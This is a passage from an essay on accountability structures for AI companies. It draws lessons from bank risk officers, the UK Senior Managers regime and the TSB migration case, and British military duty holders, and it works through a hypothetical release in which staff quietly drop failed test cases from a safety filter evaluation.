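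Risk officers can encourage risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that risk officers helped to spread new and complex derivatives. They wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and derivatives seemed to help. In an American Sociological Association news release, Pernell says that risk officers reduced banks' safety margins, and that other managers may have become less careful once their bank had appointed a risk officer.

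An AI company could repeat this mistake if it rewarded its head of safety for helping models launch. She might become skilled at finding the least protection that still satisfied the safety framework. Product managers would like that, but it would leave little margin for error if a test had underestimated the model.

Even a job title can mislead directors about what a risk officer does. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of banks, describes some risk departments that wanted to influence business decisions and others that wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. A board that expects one kind of risk officer and gets the other may wrongly believe that someone is doing the work it expected.

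Bank losses also differ from AI harms. When a bank's risks go wrong, its shareholders lose money, and the share price reflects this daily. When a model attacks another company, much of the damage falls on outsiders, and serious incidents may be years apart. A risk officer who protects shareholders well might therefore still do too little to protect the public.

### Combining builders, challengers and auditors

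For a large AI company, the best arrangement is probably to keep builders responsible for safety, have a separate team challenge them, and have auditors report to the board. This arrangement preserves the main advantage of OpenAI's merger, because safety researchers can still correct a grader during training, but someone other than the builders decides whether the correction worked. The case for it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, since the bank studies didn't compare these designs.

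Chen makes a good objection to a final checkpoint, but a separate team doesn't have to wait until the end. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking risks at every major decision to go ahead with development or deployment, including large investments. The team could therefore examine the training plan and graders before a run starts, and unfinished versions of the model during it.

They would need their own access to those versions and to the raw test results, and a budget and pay that don't depend on anyone responsible for a launch. If the head of research controls their budget and pay, they have little independence, even as a separate team. Reporting to the chief executive is better in this respect, and a direct line to the board lets the challengers appeal if they disagree with the chief executive.

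The auditors should examine the people who challenge the work as well as the people who build it. An auditor who asked for the notes of the Nimrod's independent adviser might have noticed that the adviser hadn't read the reports it approved.

This arrangement takes money and time, and a company with 30 employees can't staff it fully. Schuett suggests that a research lab without an audit team could start by giving the work to at least one person. That person would need protection from the executives whose work she examined, which is harder to provide when everyone shares an office.

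Builders may also become less careful because they expect the challengers to catch their mistakes. A company could check for this by recording who found each serious fault and when. If the challengers keep finding faults that the builders could easily have found, the builders are leaving too much to them. If the challengers find almost nothing, either the builders are very good or the challengers are missing things.

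To find out which, the company could secretly plant a few faults in a test model and see whether the challengers find them. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so directors would learn more if the challengers failed this test than if they passed.

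## How can each safety decision be tied to a named person?

A company can have builders, challengers and auditors and still be unable to identify who accepted a particular risk. British banks and the British armed forces try to avoid this by naming the people responsible in advance. Each adopted its system after a disaster for which few of the many people involved were held accountable.

### Named managers at British banks

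In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability around the time of the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission did not object to delegation, but it warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", as quoted in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms behave towards customers and markets. The regime began for banks in March 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

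A bank's most senior decision-makers need a regulator's approval before they start work. Each has a Statement of Responsibilities listing their duties. The bank also keeps a Management Responsibilities Map, a single document that shows how it divides up its management and governance. It must make somebody responsible for each of certain areas, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing.

A senior manager may delegate, but she must take reasonable steps both when delegating and to make sure her part of the business follows the rules. This is less strict than the food and drug law under which John Park was convicted over the rats in his warehouses, because a manager who took reasonable steps has done her duty even if something goes wrong. Separate rules make banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for some years so that they can cancel it. Banks can also reclaim bonuses they have already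 paid, if necessary.

### The technology chief and the letter

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, to build a new system and move the bank onto it. Most of the move took place over one weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online banking, telephone banking and all 550 branches had serious problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

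Regulators could easily tell whom to question. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had written duties that included designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register listed him as owner of the risk that the move would make TSB's systems unstable. TSB's map made each executive "ultimately accountable" for delivering their part, even if they had delegated it.

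About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about being ready, although some tests were unfinished. It depended on 85 other suppliers, four of which it considered critical. SABIS had asked those four for confirmation only the day before it wrote, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of these assurances mentioned work still to be done.

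Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' answers, and he didn't ask for an updated letter when the remaining tests ended. On 17 April he assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The directors received a 972-page memo about whether to go ahead, but not the letter.

In April 2023 the authority fined Abarca £116,600, 15% of his income in the year before the move, and reduced this to £81,620 because he settled early. It wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". It found that he had relied too heavily on the letter and hadn't reassessed SABIS after the few services that had moved early ran into trouble, but it didn't find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

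Because his responsibilities were written down, Abarca couldn't argue that SABIS was somebody else's concern, and the regulator could compare what he had told the board with what he knew at the time. It judged him on the questions he had failed to ask, so it didn't need to show that he had written the faulty code.

But Abarca's fine came five years after the move and amounted to about a tenth of one year's income. The bank paid £48.65 million, according to a news release from the Prudential Regulation Authority, and Abarca is the only person known to have paid a penalty. Others also had reasons to ask questions. TSB used the three lines model and had hired consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. In January 2018 its risk staff warned that an April move would depart from three of the principles TSB had adopted to keep the move safe. Because one executive vouched for SABIS, the directors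 may have felt less need to read the letter themselves.

### Officers who accept risk to life

After the Nimrod accident, Britain's armed forces appointed duty holders who answer personally for the risk that military flying could kill someone. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets the current rules. The head of each service is automatically a senior duty holder and appoints the others by name. These are operating duty holders, of about a major general's rank, and below them delivery duty holders, who usually command an air station. The authority checks that each has enough training and experience, and each must formally accept the duty.

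A duty holder has to be able to show that each risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing it further would take grossly disproportionate time, money or trouble. He also has to be able to show that the risk is tolerable, meaning that the benefit of flying justifies the risk that remains. If he can't show both, he should stop routine flying.

Duty holders are often commanders with targets to meet. But on air safety they answer to the Defence Secretary through a separate chain of duty holders, and no one in the ordinary chain of command is allowed to direct or try to influence them. They also have the right to go directly to the duty holder above them.

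How senior a risk's owner must be depends on how severe and how likely the risk is. Under a September 2025 version of the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210*, an accident that could kill a member of the public counts as catastrophic. If such an accident is likely at least once in ten years, the risk is high and an operating duty holder must own it. If it is likely at least once a year, the risk is very high and the head of the service must own it. The owner can delegate the work of managing the risk but always remains accountable for it. The authority published a newer version in June 2026, according to the article's update history (2026).

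Under the same rules, if the duty holder objects to a budget decision on safety grounds, his objection stays in the planning papers for as long as he maintains it. Only a named officer or official of at least a major general's rank may overrule him, and the papers must record that person's decision. Even then, nobody can make the duty holder accept the risk.

In an urgent operation, a commander may order a flight outside the limits the duty holder has set. The commander then accepts the risk and has to justify it, afterwards if there is no time to do so before. Except in the rarest cases, the duty holder should widen the limits within 72 hours or the flying should stop.

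Even this system has struggled to match accountability with power. In June 2015 the Military Aviation Authority changed its rules to make duty holders more accountable for safe operation than for maintenance. Its *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) explained that duty holders had "no authority over the standards" of maintenance. Weeks later the authority restored the old text because, as its *NAA 15 31* (2015) explains, the change had been made without proper consultation. That reason does not settle whether the original concern was right. Today's rules again make duty holders accountable for maintenance, but only for overseeing it when a separately approved organisation does the work.

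### Does naming people work?

There is more evidence from banks than from the armed forces. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The authority itself advised caution about a survey of firms by their own regulator, since firms have a reason to praise the rules to the people who enforce them. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the roughly 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of the 1,500 the regime covered. A sample of 120 can still be accurate, but a larger one wouldn't have removed the firms' incentive to answer favourably.

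A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more useful because it asked ordinary employees. In 2016, 58% agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and by 2019, 66% did. The regime may not have caused all of this modest improvement, because the survey covered more people over time and had no comparison group.

Enforcement figures are hard to interpret. The Prudential Regulation Authority opened investigations into 26 people between January 2016 and its 2020 report, and most of the cases it finished concerned conduct under older rules. The Financial Conduct Authority had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules,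 but they made only 16 such reports in about four and a half years, across roughly 7,850 senior posts. The low number could mean either that managers behaved very well or that firms avoided making reports.

Firms also cut pay after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018. But the bonus rules are older than the regime, and the authority couldn't show that naming managers had made the cuts larger or more frequent. The evidence suggests that naming managers makes it easier to find the right person to question, and 70% of the authority's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. None of the evidence shows that banks fail less often under the regime.

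The government now wants to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) confirmed plans, first published in July 2025, to let banks make some senior appointments without prior approval. The Treasury would also repeal the detailed legal requirements for Statements of Responsibilities and let regulators write their own. Some smaller changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *PS26/6* (2026). The rest depends on a bill that had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May, the law firm HSF Kramer reports. The Treasury says individual accountability will remain strong.

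The firms dislike having to update a manager's statement whenever she temporarily delegates a duty or someone covers for her. Rewriting a formal document each time may well be wasteful, but these changes make it hard to find out later who was in charge. An AI company could instead record each change as a dated line in a log, which would preserve the information with much less work.

### Box-ticking, scapegoats and hidden bad news

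The most common objection to naming people is that they will sign forms without thinking. TSB's executives each gave the board a written statement that their department was ready to move, and the statements were identical except for an extra paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's. Firms also told the Treasury that the yearly certificates for less senior staff, which can require thousands of assessments at a large firm, had become a formality. These firms would save money under lighter rules, but TSB's nearly identical statements suggest that their complaint has some merit.

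Lerner and Tetlock's review of experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that having to explain oneself often doesn't improve thinking. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who must explain a decision they have already made tend to defend it. People think most carefully when they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and how the decision was made, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

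A chief executive who opens a meeting by saying how much she hopes to launch on Tuesday biases the advice she gets. A better method is to have each adviser write down a recommendation before learning what she thinks.

Researchers also distinguish accountability for how someone made a decision (the process) from accountability for how it turned out (the outcome). Simonson and Staw (1992) asked students to invest in a product that had been doing badly. Students who expected to be evaluated on how they decided were less likely to put more money into a failing choice. An AI executive who has already spent a year and a lot of money on a model faces the same temptation to keep investing in it.

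Another reason to judge the process is that disasters are rare. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster under a careless executive and a 0.5% chance under a careful one. After ten releases, about 82% of careless executives would have a clean record (0.98¹⁰), and about 5% of careful executives would have had a disaster. A board that looked only at outcomes would reward most of the careless executives and punish some of the careful ones.

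However, later studies found limits to process accountability. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) showed that it improved judgements in simple tasks, where each piece of evidence could be weighed separately, but not in tasks where the pieces interacted. AI safety often looks more like the second kind of task. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning. Process accountability was better at getting people to share what they knew, and combining the two kept some of both advantages.

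An AI company could ask executives for forecasts it can check within weeks. For example, an executive who approves a release could predict how many users will get past its safeguards in the first month. If she is repeatedly too optimistic, the board will learn this without waiting for a disaster.

The experiments on delegation and blame suggest that a named person can also become a scapegoat. Duty holders have some protection because they can suspend flying, refuse risks they think are too high, and demand that somebody else sign for the decision when their objection is overruled. If an AI company names its head of safety without giving her comparable powers, it only settles who will be blamed. Companies should also publicly name only executives.

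The hardest objection to answer is probably that fear of punishment may lead executives to hide bad news. Some banks are nervous about hiring anyone whose mandatory reference from a former employer includes an adverse comment, and the regulator worried that firms were using references too harshly. If a single honest mistake can end a career, people will record fewer mistakes. A company can reduce the problem by punishing concealment much more severely than error, and by never cutting anyone's pay for reporting a fault or delaying a launch. It can't remove the problem completely, so testers need a way to report results without going through the executive whose record is at stake.

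### A design for an AI company

An AI company could combine the banks' written responsibilities with the duty holders' power to refuse a risk. It would name one accountable executive for each severe risk, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks. She should run the activity that creates the risk, so that she can change its schedule. A committee may advise her, but only one person signs. If she is away, a log records who has taken over and for how long. The log would fill a gap in OpenAI's rules, which let the chief executive designate somebody else to make release decisions without announcing it.

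The armed forces decide who must own a risk partly by how likely it is. AI companies usually can't estimate how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe, so when the probability is unknown they should assign the risk by severity alone. A fault that could annoy customers might need a product manager's signature. One that could help someone attack a hospital would go to the accountable executive, and anything that could kill many people would go to the chief executive.

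Someone other than the executive who owns the risk, such as the head of the team that tests safeguards, should have the authority to halt a release alone. Only the chief executive could lift the halt, in writing, and would then own the risk.

Each decision to go ahead despite a known risk would need a short written risk acceptance. In two pages, the signer can give the test results, what could go wrong, which alternatives they rejected and why, and a forecast to check later against what happened. The acceptance should also have an expiry date, because a temporary exception can otherwise become permanent, as many of the waivers at NASA did.

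If the signer rejects expert advice, he should record his reasons, and the expert should be able to correct his summary of what she said. The board's safety committee would receive his reasons and any correction before the release, while it could still reverse the decision. The head of testing would also meet the committee regularly without executives present. If she met it only in emergencies, asking for a meeting would look like an accusation, and she might delay asking.

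Her team needs money and computing power that a product manager can't take away in a busy month. The board could approve both once a year and require its own consent for any cut. Duty holders have a weaker form of this protection. They must get full and timely notice of any budget measure that might harm safety, and a chance to describe its effects.

Handover rules would matter at a company that reorganises as often as OpenAI. An incoming duty holder must review every risk to life and be personally content with it. A new AI executive could review a list of open risks, unanswered warnings and promised resources in the same way. Her predecessor, or the chief executive if the predecessor has left, would stay accountable until she signed the list. Ending a promise like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team would then require an explicit decision.

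Finally, the company should defer part of each accountable executive's pay for several years, because harm may appear long after a launch. A fine like Abarca's might be small compared with what an AI executive earns from a successful release. The board could cancel some of her unpaid shares if she ignored or hid a warning, but she would keep them if she took reasonable steps and harm occurred anyway.

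This design would slow some launches, and if a company demanded a signed acceptance for every minor fault, its executives would soon sign without reading. It is better to require one only when a model misses a safety target or the possible harm is severe. The design may also make executives harder to recruit. Banks told the Treasury that Britain's rules deter some foreign candidates, particularly Americans. A company's lawyers may dislike documents in which an executive admits to knowing about a danger, but a company that keeps no records has trouble showing that it was careful, as Boeing's directors found.

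### Nine days before a release

Suppose a company has built a filter to stop people using its new model for cyberattacks. The company requires the filter to block 99% of test attacks. The testers try 500 attacks and the filter blocks 480, or 96%. The model is due for release in nine days.

Bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. If the filter really blocked 99% of such attacks, about five of the 500 would get through, and the chance of 20 or more doing so would be less than one in a million. The difference between blocking 99% and 96% is also larger than it sounds. If attacks succeed independently, someone who tries 20 different ones has an 18% chance of getting at least one past a filter that blocks 99%, but a 56% chance if it blocks 96%.

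In a company with a vague structure, a tester tells her team leader the result on the first day. He and a product manager discuss it and agree that 16 of the 20 successful attacks are unrealistic because they need unusual patience. They may sincerely believe that excluding those 16 is fairer. Without them, the filter has blocked 480 of 484 attacks, or 99.2%. The team leader reports that the filter meets its target "after refinement of the test set", and the next summary leaves out those words.

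Two days before the launch, eight people meet the chief executive and see a slide that rates the safeguards green. She asks whether anyone has concerns, and nobody speaks, because the tester isn't there and the others believe the slide. The model is released on schedule. Six weeks later, a patient criminal group uses one of the 16 discarded methods to shut down a water company's computers.

Suppose the company has adopted the design. The head of products is accountable for criminal misuse of the model, and the head of testing has stop authority. The 96% figure goes into a log that both of them, the chief executive and the board's committee can read. Because the filter has missed its target, the release can't go ahead unless somebody signs to accept the risk.

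On the second day, the head of products proposes removing the same 16 attacks. Under the company's rules, the head of testing has to approve any change to the test. She agrees to remove three as duplicates but keeps the other 13, since real attackers can be patient. The result rises to 96.6%, still well short. The engineers think they can repair the filter in three weeks, so waiting for the repair would delay the launch by at least 12 days.

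The head of products wants to launch on time and repair the filter afterwards. He argues that a competitor's model is just as capable and that customers have made plans. The head of testing advises against it in writing and halts the release. On the fifth day the chief executive, who has told neither of them her preference, reads both arguments. She decides to release the model, with its most dangerous hacking abilities switched off, to 300 customers whose identities the company has checked. Everyone else must wait until the repaired filter passes a test with new attacks.

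She has lifted part of the halt, so she is now responsible for the remaining risk. In her written acceptance, she gives the 96.6% figure, explains why she thinks a smaller release is safe enough, and predicts no more than two successful attacks in the first 30 days. The acceptance expires after those 30 days. The committee reads it before the launch and asks how quickly the company can cut off a customer.

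Under this design, the chief executive could have released the model to everyone, provided she recorded why she was rejecting the advice and told the committee in time for it to object. A reckless chief executive with a weak board could still launch a dangerous model. The limited release could also go wrong, for example if thieves stole a checked customer's password and got an attack past the filter.

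In either company an investigator would arrive after the damage. The table shows what she could establish.

| Question | Vague structure | The design |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew that the filter had blocked only 96%, and when? | The tester, the team leader and the product manager; perhaps others, if they remember | Everyone with access to the log, from the first day |
| Who changed the test? | Two people in a conversation, if either admits it | The head of testing, who removed three duplicates and gave her reasons |
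| What did the experts advise? | Nothing in writing; silence at a meeting | Not to launch until the filter met its target |
| What other choices were there? | Unknown | Waiting, a limited release or a full release |
| Who accepted the risk? | Possibly nobody, since the chief executive thought the filter had passed | The chief executive, in a signed document |
| Could the board have stopped it? | In theory, but it didn't know | Yes, and its questions are on record |
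| Did the company keep to its conditions? | There were none | The investigator can compare the customer list and the forecast with what happened |

At the vague company, the investigator might conclude that the team leader misled the chief executive. That would be partly true, but she would also have to ask why one person could both change a safety test and report its result, and why nobody had the job of preventing that. At the other company, she could start with the decision. She might find that the chief executive made a reasonable choice and was unlucky, or that 300 customers were too many to watch.

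### Signs that the design exists only on paper

The easiest way to test the design is to ask five employees separately who can stop the next release. If they give different names, or all name a committee, the published chart doesn't describe how the company works. An outsider can also ask each accountable executive when she last changed a deadline or spent money to reduce the risk she is responsible for. An executive who needs someone else's permission for both lacks the powers that should come with her title.

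In the documents, identical statements from different departments, as at TSB, suggest that one person wrote them and the rest signed, as do risk acceptances that a company renews word for word. Dates matter even more, because an acceptance signed after the launch, or a log entry added after an incident had begun, is a defence rather than a decision. A very long file is suspect if it lacks the most important letter.

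If a company has never halted a release, recorded a disagreement or let an acceptance expire, people are probably settling their disagreements before anything reaches the record, though the company may be unusually safe. It is also a warning sign if the chief executive lifts every halt within a day, because the head of testing then has no real power to stop a release and will eventually give up trying.

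Pay is the sign of a company's priorities that executives find hardest to fake. The board can compare bonuses before and after a serious incident, and between executives who delayed launches and those who didn't. If the head of products got his full bonus after ignoring a warning, while the tester who delayed the release missed hers, employees will know which behaviour the company wants.
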